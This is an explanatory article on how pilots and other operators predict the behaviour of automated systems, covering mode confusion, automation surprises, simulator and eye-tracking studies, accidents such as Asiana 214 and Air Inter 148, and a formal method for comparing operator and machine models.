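# Cascading reactions between operators and automated systems: expectation, surprise and accidents

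## What operators of automated systems have to predict

Automated systems fly airliners, keep cars in their lanes and regulate chemical plants, but a human operator, such as a pilot, driver or control-room worker, usually remains in charge. The operator sets goals, monitors the system as it handles moment-to-moment control, and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control.

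Supervising an automated system works as long as the operator can predict what the system will do. Someone steering by hand sees the effect of each movement almost at once, but when a supervisor presses a button, the effect may come minutes later or depend on something typed before departure. Until the effect appears, the operator acts on what they expect to happen. If the system does something else, the operator corrects it, but the correction can also have an unforeseen effect, and a small discrepancy can grow into an accident. Most of the research on this process comes from aviation, which has the best records of any high-risk industry.

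### Flying by targets

Pilots of modern airliners fly by hand for only a small part of each flight. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for airline crews, describes the systems that control the aircraft the rest of the time. The autopilot steers the aircraft and moves the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. The autothrust sets engine power. A flight management system stores the planned route, speeds and altitudes, and sends targets to the autopilot and autothrust.

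Pilots can give the automation short-term or long-term instructions. They can dial a heading, speed or altitude into a panel in front of them, and the aircraft responds immediately. Or they can type a whole flight plan into a keyboard unit, and the flight management system follows it for hours, making the aircraft turn, climb and slow as the plan requires.

How the aircraft responds to a target depends on the mode, a state in which the system follows a particular set of rules. For example, in a climb the autothrust keeps the engines at a fixed setting and the autopilot controls speed by pitching the nose. In level cruise the autopilot holds the altitude and the autothrust controls speed. Dialing in a lower speed therefore raises the nose in a climb but reduces thrust in cruise. Both responses are correct, but a pilot who is mistaken about which mode is active (mode confusion) will expect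 the wrong one and may make a mode error, an action that would have been right in the mode the pilot thought was active.

Pilots read the flight mode annunciator, a small strip of abbreviated text on the main flight display, to find out which modes are active. It lists the modes that control the aircraft now and any "armed" mode, which will take over when a condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching the radio beam that leads down to the runway. Airbus wants crews to ask themselves, whenever they make an entry, what they want the aircraft to fly now and what they want it to fly next. They should anticipate the result of an action, carry out the action, then confirm the result on the displays and say it aloud.

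Modes can also change without new input from the pilot, which is called an indirect mode change. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a set of studies of pilots and flight management systems, describe modes that change because the aircraft has reached a target or because the software is protecting it from an unsafe condition. For example, if the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 has selected a climb too steep for the aircraft to keep its speed, the autopilot switches from vertical-speed mode to level change mode, and the rate of climb changes. Hutchins, in *The integrated mode management interface*, a NASA report, counts anticipating such changes as part of the pilot's work, along with choosing modes and switching between them.

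### What prediction depends on

To predict what a machine will do, an operator needs some idea of how it works, which psychologists call a mental model. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* describes this as a working knowledge of a system's structure, its dynamics and what causes what. A driver who believes that cruise control will hold the set speed downhill as well as uphill has a mental model of it, though the model may be wrong for that particular car. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman pointed out that people build these models from what the system shows them, its surroundings and the instructions they are given, rather than from the designer's drawings. A machine that shows little of how it works therefore leaves them with a poor model.

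To predict what a machine will do, operators also need to know its present state, and they can miss this information even when it is available. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, recounts a crew's report of a fuel leak on a three-engined jet at 35,000 feet. As one wing grew lighter, the autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further and further to the right. All three crew members could have seen the wheel turning, but none noticed until the flight engineer saw a fuel gauge falling and went back to look at the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, the engineer had read the original report but still missed the wheel's movement.

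The position of the wheel was available but not observable. Observability is how easily an operator can tell from the displays what the system is doing and what it will do next. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) propose a demanding test: a good display helps people notice more than they were looking for. They think the flight mode annunciator fails that test. One pilot told them that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it." Airbus asks crews to announce every change on the annunciator. Woods and Sarter reply, in effect, that telling people to look harder or call things out is generally a poor way to redirect their attention when the situation is changing. Low observability makes a system opaque. The cause may be the display, or the logic behind it may be too complicated to follow.

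A system's authority is the extent to which it can act on its own and override the operator's inputs. Antilock brakes have considerable authority because they regulate brake pressure in a hard stop however firmly the driver presses the pedal. Drivers can accept this because the brakes do only one thing, and only briefly. An autopilot with wide authority can keep doing the wrong thing for a long time, or do the right thing silently until it reaches the limits of its control.

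An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. For example, an aircraft may fly past the point where it should have begun its descent, or pass through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. By then the aircraft is already going somewhere they did not intend, and they may have little time to recover.

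### Three questions, three conditions

The best-known description of operators' experience with automation comes from pilots of the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners to replace most of the old dials with screens and a flight management computer. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), Earl Wiener followed crews at two American airlines for three years. The crews were mostly enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and error. They also kept asking three questions about the automation: What is it doing? Why did it do that? What will it do next?

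With a better display, a pilot might be able to answer "What is it doing?" from the display alone. Answering "Why did it do that?" takes a mental model of the system, because the reason may be a rule the pilot has never encountered or an entry made an hour earlier. To answer "What will it do next?", the pilot needs to know both the system's current state and the rules for leaving it. This is the only one of the three questions that a pilot can ask in time to prevent a surprise. Woods and Sarter later added other questions they heard, some of which concern control more than understanding, such as "How do I stop this machine from doing this?"

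From their own studies and other people's, Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are likeliest when three conditions meet:

- the system acts without an immediately preceding command from the operator;
- the operator's mental model has gaps;
- feedback about what the system is doing, and is about to do, is weak.

It makes sense that the combination matters. A pilot who has just pressed a button is already watching for the result. A pilot who knows the rules can work out when a mode change is due and look at the annunciator at the right moment. A pilot with no reason to look may still notice strong feedback. Without any of these, the pilot can learn of the change only from the aircraft's behaviour. Woods and Sarter drew their conclusion about the combination from surveys, incident reports and simulator studies taken together. The pattern across these many cases is persuasive, but they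 did not measure how much each condition contributes or test whether the pattern always holds.

The same pattern occurred at sea on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose electronic chart combined satellite positions with other navigation data. When the ship lost the satellite signal, the navigation system switched without any command to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone. The chart still showed the ship on its intended course and did not indicate that the quality of the data had dropped. The crew evidently did not expect the chart to look the same with or without the signal. Lee and Seppelt recount that the crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, past lights on the shore and water whose colour signalled shoals, until the ship ran aground.

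### From too much automation to too little feedback

The modern discussion starts with *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum by Wiener and Curry (1980). Cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate almost any cockpit task. Wiener and Curry asked whether one should, and suspected that flight decks might already be automated beyond the best point. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which warns pilots when they are about to hit terrain, with a dramatic fall in such accidents after Congress required it in 1974, despite its false alarms, but they doubted that automation would remove human error.

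Wiener and Curry illustrate this with the Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner with a device that feathered the propeller of a failed engine on takeoff, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On a departure from Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose triggered it on a healthy right engine. This led the crew to shut down the left engine, which was still giving power, and the flight ended in a fatal ditching in the Pacific. Wiener and Curry's first design guideline requires that operators can easily interpret what a system is doing, so that they can detect and diagnose its failures. Three years later, Bainbridge (1983) argued in "Ironies of Automation" that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them.

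In a paper published by the Royal Society in 1990, Norman argued that accidents happened because automated systems told their operators too little. By the end of the 1980s, many people blamed "overautomation" instead. One of his cases was a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman then asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The flying would be just as automatic for the captain, but the first officer would probably have remarked, well before the limit, that the aircraft needed more and more correction. On this argument, automated systems should keep their operators informed the way a good colleague does.

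Norman also cites a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft came in too low at Cape Cod, and the first officer failed to notice that the captain, who seldom answered callouts anyway, had become incapacitated. The case supports the claim that missing feedback can cause this kind of accident by itself, but it also weakens the thought experiment, which relies on a first officer who speaks up. People are better than autopilots at commenting on what they are doing, but they don't do it reliably. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman cites, captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

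Norman acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a system that would recognise unforeseen anomalies and report them at the right moment without becoming a nuisance, although any competent programmer could write a warning for one known problem, such as an autopilot holding too much correction. The alarms of the time mostly went off at a single threshold, and crews already had too many of them. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman repeated his concern that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because its supervisors come to expect it to do its job.

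During the 1990s researchers looked for the mechanism in cockpits and simulators, and Sarter and Woods's experiments were the most detailed of these studies. By 1998 Woods and Sarter had rejected the two usual explanations, "human error" and "over-automation", and instead described a breakdown in coordination between crew and machine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, published a report in 1996 on the interfaces between crews and flight decks, which a joint working group of regulators, industry and researchers updated in 2013. Current FAA guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that airlines hold every pilot responsible for knowing the aircraft's actual and desired path and for being able to fly it by hand. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* still recommends Wiener and Curry's questions of 1980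 as "timeless".

### The loop

A single surprise is usually harmless, but it becomes dangerous in a cascade, where each unexpected response by the machine or operator prompts another and the time left to recover shrinks. In each round, the operator forms an expectation from a mental model and a recent look at the displays, then acts on it, even if only by leaving the system alone. The system responds according to the mode it is actually in. The operator notices, often late, that the response is wrong and tries to correct it. But the correction is based on the same faulty understanding, and the system's state has changed in the meantime, so the result may be unexpected as well. This is why Airbus tells crews not to reprogram the automation while the flight path is in doubt, but to switch to a simpler mode or fly by hand and deal with the computer afterwards.

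One 737-300 crew, whose report Sarter and Woods collected, was surprised twice by the automation, and their response to the first surprise led to the second. Air traffic control had told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they did not change the cruise altitude in the flight management computer. They expected the aircraft to start descending automatically at the computed point. It flew past that point without descending, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time the crew had found the old entry and begun the descent, the aircraft was well above the computed path, and the automation descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to it. The steep descent triggered an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft up to its maximum speed.

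## How operators form expectations, and where these go wrong

Many of the surprises that Sarter and Woods collected from Boeing 737-300 pilots began with a reasonable prediction. Several pilots described slowing the aircraft during cruise by typing a lower speed into the cruise page of the flight management computer. They expected the aircraft to stay slow when the descent began, but it accelerated, because the computer does not copy the change to the descent page, which still held the faster speed entered before departure.

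The pilot in this example based the prediction on a correct rule, that the aircraft will fly the speed typed in, and on a simplified picture of the system, in which the aircraft has one target speed. Nothing seemed to be in doubt, so the pilot had no reason to open the descent page and check.

### Rules, models and glances

*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) describes how pilots form such predictions. It distinguishes the pilot's mental models from a situation model, which is the pilot's picture of the current state of the flight and where it is heading. To build the situation model, the pilot recalls the mental models that seem relevant and fills in current values from the displays, the radio and the other pilot. The pilot then uses the situation model to predict what the next glance at an instrument should show.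 The pilot moves on if the reading roughly matches the prediction, and otherwise looks for an explanation.

In interviews that Mumaw and Billman cite in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, pilots generally had a strong expectation of what they would see before they looked at a display. This expectation lets pilots read the instruments much faster and guides where they look. For example, a pilot starting a climb watches speed and thrust as well as altitude, because the aircraft needs more thrust to keep its speed while climbing. But if the pilot's situation model is wrong, it will direct attention to the wrong place, and the pilot may never see the reading that would correct it.

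Expectations can also affect what people see when they do look. The crew of Spanair Flight 5022 went through the correct checklist before take-off but did not notice that the flaps, which give a wing extra lift at low speed, were in the wrong position. A fault had disabled the warning that should have alerted them, and the aircraft crashed shortly after leaving the runway.

When a reading contradicts the expectation, the operator's reaction depends largely on whether they can find the reason. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the difference between surprise and confusion. In its experiment, 30 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that sometimes mishandled their requests. To cause surprise, the car played music by an artist whose name resembled the one requested, so the reason for the mistake was clear. To cause confusion, it played something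 unrelated. Nobody was supervising the driving and the mistakes were harmless, but pilots can also be surprised or confused. If an aircraft accelerates into a descent, a pilot who remembers the second page will only be surprised, while one who has never heard of it will be confused.

Pilots also watch the automation more closely where it has failed them before. Interviews reported by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) suggest that pilots trusted a system more, and watched it less, when they thought it was reliable. They were wary of mode changes, and one pilot described "treating the automation like a bad copilot" during them. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but it only protects pilots against problems they already know about.

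### How routine success hides gaps

A pilot can fly for years with a faulty mental model if the faulty part never matters. The psychologist Randall Mumaw, then at Boeing, described how this happens in *What's it doing now?* (2000), a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society. Courses for pilots moving to a computerised cockpit taught them how to carry out tasks, but little about why the system behaved as it did or when to use which mode. Airlines expected them to learn the rest in service, where they had no teacher. The displays showed little about the system's state, and its rules were so complicated that its behaviour could seem inconsistent. The pilots ended up with a few procedures that worked, but no framework for reasoning about anything else.

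Sarter and Woods saw the beginnings of this when they observed ten crews training for the 737-300. The pilots soon learned the standard tasks, but a pilot who could correctly describe what the autothrottle (Boeing's name for autothrust) does during take-off and climb might be unable to work out what it would do if the crew abandoned the take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which people can recite but do not apply when it is needed.

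The pilots also tended to think they were using two separate systems, the panel for short-term instructions and the keyboard unit for the flight plan. When the keyboard became too complicated, they "escaped" to the panel. To an engineer, the two are parts of one system, and settings on one can override the other. For instance, the aircraft will not begin a programmed descent unless the pilot has also dialled a lower altitude on the panel. If the pilot forgets, the aircraft stays at cruising altitude and slows down.

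The escape works well in ordinary flying, which adds to the problem because the pilot can get the aircraft where it needs to go without learning what the computer was doing. The pilot then has less and less reason to find out.

### The Boeing 737-300 experiment

Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight to find gaps that ordinary flights don't reveal, basing it on problems that pilots had reported and trainees had shown. Of the twenty airline pilots who took part, fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator with working cockpit instruments. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind them, introducing failures and recording what the pilot did.

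Some of the tests were tasks or failures the pilot had to handle. Others were questions the experimenters asked during quiet parts of the flight, without stopping the simulation. The experimenters didn't use a classroom test because it would only have shown whether pilots remembered their knowledge, not whether they could use it in the cockpit.

On routine work, such as changing the route, setting up a holding pattern or preparing an instrument approach, fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty. On seven other tasks, more than 14 showed deficiencies. The table gives the main results for those seven tasks.

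| What the pilot had to do or explain | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle; 3 of the 4 knew why |
| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during the take-off run | 5 predicted both, 12 predicted one, 3 predicted neither |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude; 8 knew only that it depended on altitude |
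| Leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three methods; 7 knew none |
| Explain how the aircraft holds its speed in two kinds of automatic descent | 9 could explain one kind, 8 the other |
| Explain what happens if the beam for the descent angle fails | 54% knew for a failure above 1,500 feet, 15% for one below |

The abandoned take-off shows how a standard correction can cause a new problem when the operator doesn't know one of the system's rules. When a take-off begins with the autothrottle on, the system moves the thrust levers forward to the take-off setting and keeps driving them toward it until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. It then switches to a mode called throttle hold, in which the levers stay wherever the pilot puts them. If a pilot abandons the take-off at 80 knots and pulls the levers back, they will stay back. At 40 knots,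 the autothrottle will push them forward again unless the pilot disconnects it.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots described the usual procedure of pulling the levers back, applying reverse thrust and braking. When the experimenters asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised that they had left out a step. Two others were unsure, so they said they would hold the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods judged that 13 of the 16 did not understand how the autothrottle worked during take-off, and that the other three knew the modes but had not applied that knowledge.

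The pilots only described what they would do, so the result does not show that 16 of them would have lost control of the thrust. In a real take-off a pilot might well feel the levers move and resist, as some argued afterwards. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not know that the levers will move is unlikely to be ready. The test did show that most of these pilots would have been relying on a reflex while they also had to keep the aircraft straight and stop it.

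Some wrong answers were sensible guesses from a simplified model. An aircraft in approach mode follows radio beams down to the runway, but air traffic control may suddenly tell the crew to turn away. To leave the mode, pilots had to press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, switch off both the autopilot and the flight directors (which display steering guidance), or retune a radio. Six pilots thought they could press the approach button a second time, and five thought they could select a different vertical mode, because many machines work that way. A pilot who tried these methods first would lose time at low altitude.

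The experimenters also made the beam for the descent angle fail at about 3,000 feet. The beam's indicator and the steering guidance disappeared from the display the pilots were watching, but some pilots took several minutes to notice. A warning flag appeared only on the standby attitude indicator, a backup instrument. The only sign of the failure on the main display was the missing information, and the pilots had no reason to check for that.

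### What experience taught, and what it did not

The experienced pilots had learned from flying the aircraft in service. Five of the six trainees entered a new target and then forgot to switch on the mode that would use it, making this mistake nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each. All the experienced pilots could program an intermediate descent from cruise, but five of the six trainees could not describe how.

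But the two groups differed markedly on only three of the tests. In service flying, pilots quickly notice a forgotten mode selection because the aircraft does not do what they have just asked. This feedback is also frequent, because crews often have to change altitude. Few pilots will ever abandon a take-off at 40 knots or lose a radio beam on the approach. Experience seems to have removed only the errors that gave prompt and frequent feedback. This is a tentative interpretation, because there were only six trainees to compare.

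Pilots may also grow more confident without filling these gaps. In the survey that preceded the experiment, 45% of 135 pilots agreed that the 737-300's flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. Among the 37 with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, about two-thirds disagreed. Yet pilots with comparable experience did badly on most of the unusual events in the simulator, and one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

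Sarter and Woods call this miscalibration, meaning that people misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because different people answered the survey and flew the simulator, and the researchers chose events they expected to be difficult. A pilot could truthfully claim to understand the system well enough for every situation they had faced and still fail such a test. The choice of events also means that the failure rates do not measure how often crews get into trouble on ordinary flights. If the researchers are right about miscalibration, though, asking pilots what they do not understand will miss the gaps that matter most.

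The two researchers later collected accounts of automation surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority than that of the older Boeings. The problem was therefore not limited to the 737-300 or to one manufacturer.

### What eye tracking adds

The 737-300 experiment tested what pilots knew but could not show where they looked. To find out, Sarter, Mumaw and the psychologist Christopher Wickens used a camera system to record the eye movements of 20 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400. According to Mumaw, ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator, then took a test of their mental models.

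Mumaw and colleagues compiled figures showing that pilots on an automatic approach spent about 14% of their time looking at the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, and 2% looking at the flight mode annunciator, which shows the automation's current modes. The 2% figure need not be a fault, because a pilot can read a few abbreviations in a single glance. It matters more whether the pilot looks when the mode changes.

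Often it did not. The researchers counted a miss when a pilot had not looked at the new mode within 20 seconds of a change. Pilots missed:

- 34% of changes they had made themselves;
- 31% of changes that the system made without a command but that they could expect from what the aircraft was doing;
- 40% of uncommanded changes that were less expected.

The last two figures fit the idea that pilots look where they expect something to happen, but the difference between them is small. About a third of the time, even pilots who had just selected a mode themselves did not check the annunciator. Perhaps they watched the aircraft respond instead, or were confident enough not to check.

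In another part of the flight, the aircraft was cruising in a mode that would hold its altitude past the point where the descent should begin. Four of the 20 pilots changed the mode in time. Nine others looked at the mode's name on the display but did nothing. For the remaining seven, either the pilot did not look or the equipment lost the data. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it had not descended.

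Three times during each flight, the researchers also made the annunciator show the wrong mode for that stage and left it there for several minutes. About half the pilots looked at it each time, giving 31 cases in total, but in only one did the pilot point out the error. In the other cases, the pilots may not have taken in what they saw, may not have known the modes well enough to recognise the error, or may have seen the aircraft flying normally and trusted its behaviour over the annunciator.

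Björklund and colleagues (2006) recorded the eye movements of six complete crews, each of which flew a simulated 737 twice from Amsterdam to London. Mumaw and colleagues report that the modes changed 521 times over the 12 flights. Airlines commonly ask pilots to look at each change and then announce it, but these crews made only 146 announcements. In 114 of them, the pilot had not looked at the mode annunciator before speaking. These pilots were announcing the mode they expected. The announcement is supposed to make both pilots check the annunciator, but here it mostly told one pilot what the other expected.

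### Looking is not the same as knowing

Mumaw and Billman caution against concluding from the eye movements in these experiments that pilots who miss a mode change do not know what the aircraft is doing. The nine pilots who looked at the altitude-holding mode and did not change it show that looking does not guarantee understanding. People's minds wander while their eyes stay on a display, and they can miss things in plain view. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), almost half the viewers following one part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.

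A pilot who does not look directly at a display may still know what it shows. Pilots can detect movement at the edge of their vision, such as a scrolling altitude scale, and a pilot who selected a mode, or heard a colleague select it, may already know that it is active. So a pilot who did not look at the annunciator after 34% of mode selections was not necessarily wrong about the mode in those cases. The pilot had not checked it, though, which matters when the selection fails or the system does something else.

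Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with evidence of what pilots do with the controls, what they say, whether the aircraft ends up where it should, and what they know about the relevant mode. The case of the missed descent meets this standard better than the miss rates do, because the researchers knew where most of the pilots had looked, saw that 16 had taken no effective action, and heard many of them express surprise.

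### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

In July 2013 a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines approached San Francisco too slowly and hit the seawall in front of the runway, killing three passengers. The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to hold the approach speed, as it normally would. But he had earlier selected a mode in which the autopilot controls speed by pitching the nose. When he then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, the autothrottle went into hold mode, which left no automatic system controlling the speed.

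The hold mode is very similar to the one in the 737 take-off test. In that test, only eight of the 20 pilots predicted that the mode would appear. It is helpful during take-off because the pilot can pull the levers back and they will stay there. On the approach to San Francisco, the levers also stayed where the pilot had put them, at idle, and the aircraft kept slowing.

The crew could have worked out from the annunciator that nothing was controlling the speed, but only by combining several indications. On this kind of display, a pilot first reads the autothrottle mode. If that is not a speed mode, the pilot reads the vertical mode to see whether the autopilot is using pitch to control speed, and then checks that the autopilot is on. A pilot who already believes that the autothrottle is holding the speed has little reason to go through these steps.

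A false expectation can only be part of the explanation, because the falling airspeed was on the displays in front of the crew. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance Impossible*, cite the accident as one in a series of monitoring failures, and Mumaw and colleagues use it as an example of a monitoring pilot who did not call out a deviation in time. False expectation and poor monitoring are compatible explanations, because people check a quantity less often when they think a reliable machine is controlling it.

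Investigators rarely know where a crew was looking, and they usually infer poor monitoring from what the pilots missed. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) suggests that diligent pilots may also miss things because both are watching the same instruments. Jarvis tracked the eyes of 17 crews in a 737 simulator. When the crews switched from flying by hand to the autopilot, the flying pilot looked less at the attitude indicator and more at the navigation display, and so did the monitoring pilot. A second pilot who shares the first pilot's expectations may therefore add less protection than one would assume.

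### One pilot's knowledge, or a crew's shared understanding

Most of the research described so far attributes surprise to a gap in someone's knowledge or attention. On this view, a well-informed and attentive pilot would have known what state the system was in. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), a field survey in aviation, calls this the individual-cognition model and compares it with a "sensemaking" model, in which people continually work out together what is happening, using displays, procedures and each other's remarks. They are surprised when events stop fitting the account they have built.

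The psychologist Sidney Dekker defends the sensemaking view. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (2019), he discusses an accident to which culture, faulty mental models and old equipment all contributed. The pilots had received no training, written guidance or documentation that would have prepared them for what the automation did, and they had probably never encountered it in service. Dekker concludes that examining these circumstances is more useful than looking for poor performance by individuals.

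This objection is fair against the verdict that a pilot "should have known", but weaker against Sarter and Woods, who blamed the problems on the way designers had fitted pilots and automation together. Dekker accepts that faulty mental models contributed to the accident. The two sides disagree mainly about how far an explanation should go. An explanation of Asiana 214 could stop at the pilot's misunderstanding of the hold mode. The American accident investigators went further and named Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training among the contributing factors, because neither had described the system's logic adequately.

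There is little direct evidence for preferring one model. *Models of Automation Surprise* reports that the survey data fitted the sensemaking model well. But pilots describing a surprise already know how it ended, and a good fit does not show how much their own knowledge contributed. By contrast, the 737-300 experiment tested each pilot with an instructor who carried out instructions, so it could reveal gaps in one person's knowledge but not whether a real crew would have filled them.

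Some of Sarter and Woods's own survey results support the wider view. The airline's 737-300s ran three slightly different versions of the flight management software, which required different formats for the same entry. Pilots sent in 54 reports of difficulty entering data, many of them about entries that the computer had rejected for this reason, often when the crew was short of time. The error message did not explain what was wrong. A pilot who knew one version thoroughly could still have an entry rejected on the next aircraft, and more diligent monitoring would not have prevented it.

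## Mode confusion: the same action with different effects

Modes within one aircraft can cause the same trouble as different software versions across a fleet, because a control may now do something different from what it did a minute ago.

Sarter and Woods cite Norman's point that people make more errors when the rules change and they have to do the same thing differently in different modes. A mode error requires both an operator's mistake and a machine whose rules change, so blaming only the operator leaves out part of the cause.

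Early research on mode errors dealt mainly with simple devices such as word processors, where being in the wrong mode causes no trouble until the user types. An autopilot, however, keeps flying in whatever mode is active, so a pilot who is wrong about the mode can get into trouble by doing nothing.

### Three ways to lose track of the mode

Operators sometimes select a mode by accident. In the Airbus A320's open descent mode, for example, the engines go to idle and the autopilot controls speed by pitching the nose. Sarter and Woods list three ways to enter this mode. The obvious way is to select a lower altitude and pull the altitude knob. Pulling the speed knob while the aircraft is in a mode called expedite also engages open descent, so a pilot who only wants to change the speed may change the descent mode too. The aircraft also enters open descent if the pilot selects a lower altitude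 while it is levelling off at the previous one.

Other operators choose the right mode and later forget which one they chose. This is more likely when the choice has no visible effect at first, or when two people share the controls. One pilot can change a mode without the other's agreement, and the effect of the next input may depend on entries that only the first pilot remembers.

Operators can also miss an indirect mode change. Sarter and Woods believe this contributed to the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, so the automation had begun levelling off. When the pilot selected a lower altitude, the aircraft went into open descent, a mode in which the altitude limits in the flight plan do not apply. With the engines at idle, it had to descend steeply to keep its speed. The crew discovered the mode change 10 seconds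 before impact, too late to recover.

The indirect change at Bangalore was dangerous only because it altered the effect of the pilot's next action. Sarter and Woods infer from that action that the pilot did not know the aircraft had started levelling off.

It is hard to establish how often crews lose track in each of these ways. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 incident reports from American airline crews who had been surprised by their automation. They classified the reports by what surprised the crew, and only 10 were unexpected mode changes. A crew that missed a mode change and then flew through its assigned altitude would probably count as one of the 33 altitude surprises instead. They could identify a source for 213 of the events, and 140 of those began with a pilot's error in operating the automation. Wrong selections and entries therefore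 seem common, but the reports don't show how many pilots missed an indirect mode change.

### Air Inter Flight 148

Even a full accident investigation may be unable to determine whether the crew made a wrong selection or forgot which mode was active. On 20 January 1992 an A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg at night when it descended far too steeply and hit a mountain. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

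Pilots of the A320 used the same knob to set either a descent angle or a descent rate, and read the number in the same window. A separate button switched between the two. The crew of Flight 148 probably wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, which the window showed as 33.

The size of the difference depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground. At 150 knots, a typical speed for an approach, an aircraft covers 150 × 6,076 ÷ 60, or about 15,200 feet, in a minute. The two settings then have very different results:

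- At an angle of 3.3 degrees, the aircraft descends 15,200 × tan 3.3°, or about 880 feet, each minute.
- At a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, it descends almost four times as fast, at an angle of about 12 degrees.

In each nautical mile, the aircraft loses about 1,320 feet instead of 350.

Sarter and Woods point out that the display did little to distinguish the two meanings. A pilot would read one target aloud as "two thousand five hundred feet" and the other as "two point five degrees", but in the window they looked almost the same, so the pilot had to check the mode indication as well as the number.

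French investigators could not determine exactly what the crew had done. The pilots may have confused the modes, either by forgetting to switch from rate to angle or by trying to switch and failing, or they may have dialled the wrong number.

### Running two models side by side

In most of these cases the aircraft followed one set of rules and the pilots expected another. Designers could look for such differences before an aircraft flies by writing down both sets of rules and comparing them.

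In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani describe a machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. An event may be an operator's action, such as pressing a button, or it may be automatic. The operator's model is a simpler set of states and transitions, based on what the operator can learn from the display, the manual and training. The analyst starts the two models together and feeds both the same events. The models may differ in detail, but they must agree about the modes that matter for the operator's task.

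To write this in symbols, let *q* be the machine's current state and *p* the current state of the operator's model. After an event *e*, the machine moves to the state M(*q*, *e*). The operator may see the event, see a signal that could stand for several events, or see nothing. Π(*e*) is what the operator sees, with ε meaning nothing. If the operator sees a signal, the operator's model moves to U(*p*, Π(*e*)); otherwise it stays at *p*. The analyst then examines every pair (*q*, *p*) that some sequence of events can produce, looking for three kinds of problem:

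- An error state is a pair in which the operator's model has the wrong mode: mode(*q*) ≠ mode(*p*).
- In a blocking state, the machine can make a visible change that the operator's model does not contain. For some event *e*, M(*q*, *e*) exists and Π(*e*) ≠ ε, but U(*p*, Π(*e*)) does not exist.
- In an augmenting state, the operator's model contains an action that the machine will not carry out. For some action *a*, U(*p*, *a*) exists but M(*q*, *a*) does not.

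The augmenting state comes from *Toward Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (Degani and Heymann, 2007). The paper also replaces the blocking state with a narrower "restricting" state, which covers only changes the operator can trigger.

An error state is mode confusion in the ordinary sense. Blocking and augmenting states can occur while the operator still knows which mode the system is in. When a 737-300 switches to level change mode because the selected climb is too steep, a pilot who does not know this rule is in a blocking state. The six pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment who thought they could leave approach mode by pressing its button again would have been in an augmenting state.

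Heymann and Degani's example is a vehicle transmission with three gears, which the driver changes by pushing a lever up or down. Within each gear, the transmission also shifts automatically between settings the driver cannot see. The low gear has three of these, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose the driver believes one push of the lever always moves the transmission up one gear. The table compares this belief with the machine's rules for the low gear.

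| Machine's state | After an automatic up-shift | After the driver pushes the lever up | What the driver expects from the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L2 | Medium | Medium |
| L2 | L3 | Medium | Medium |
| L3 | no further up-shift | High | Medium |

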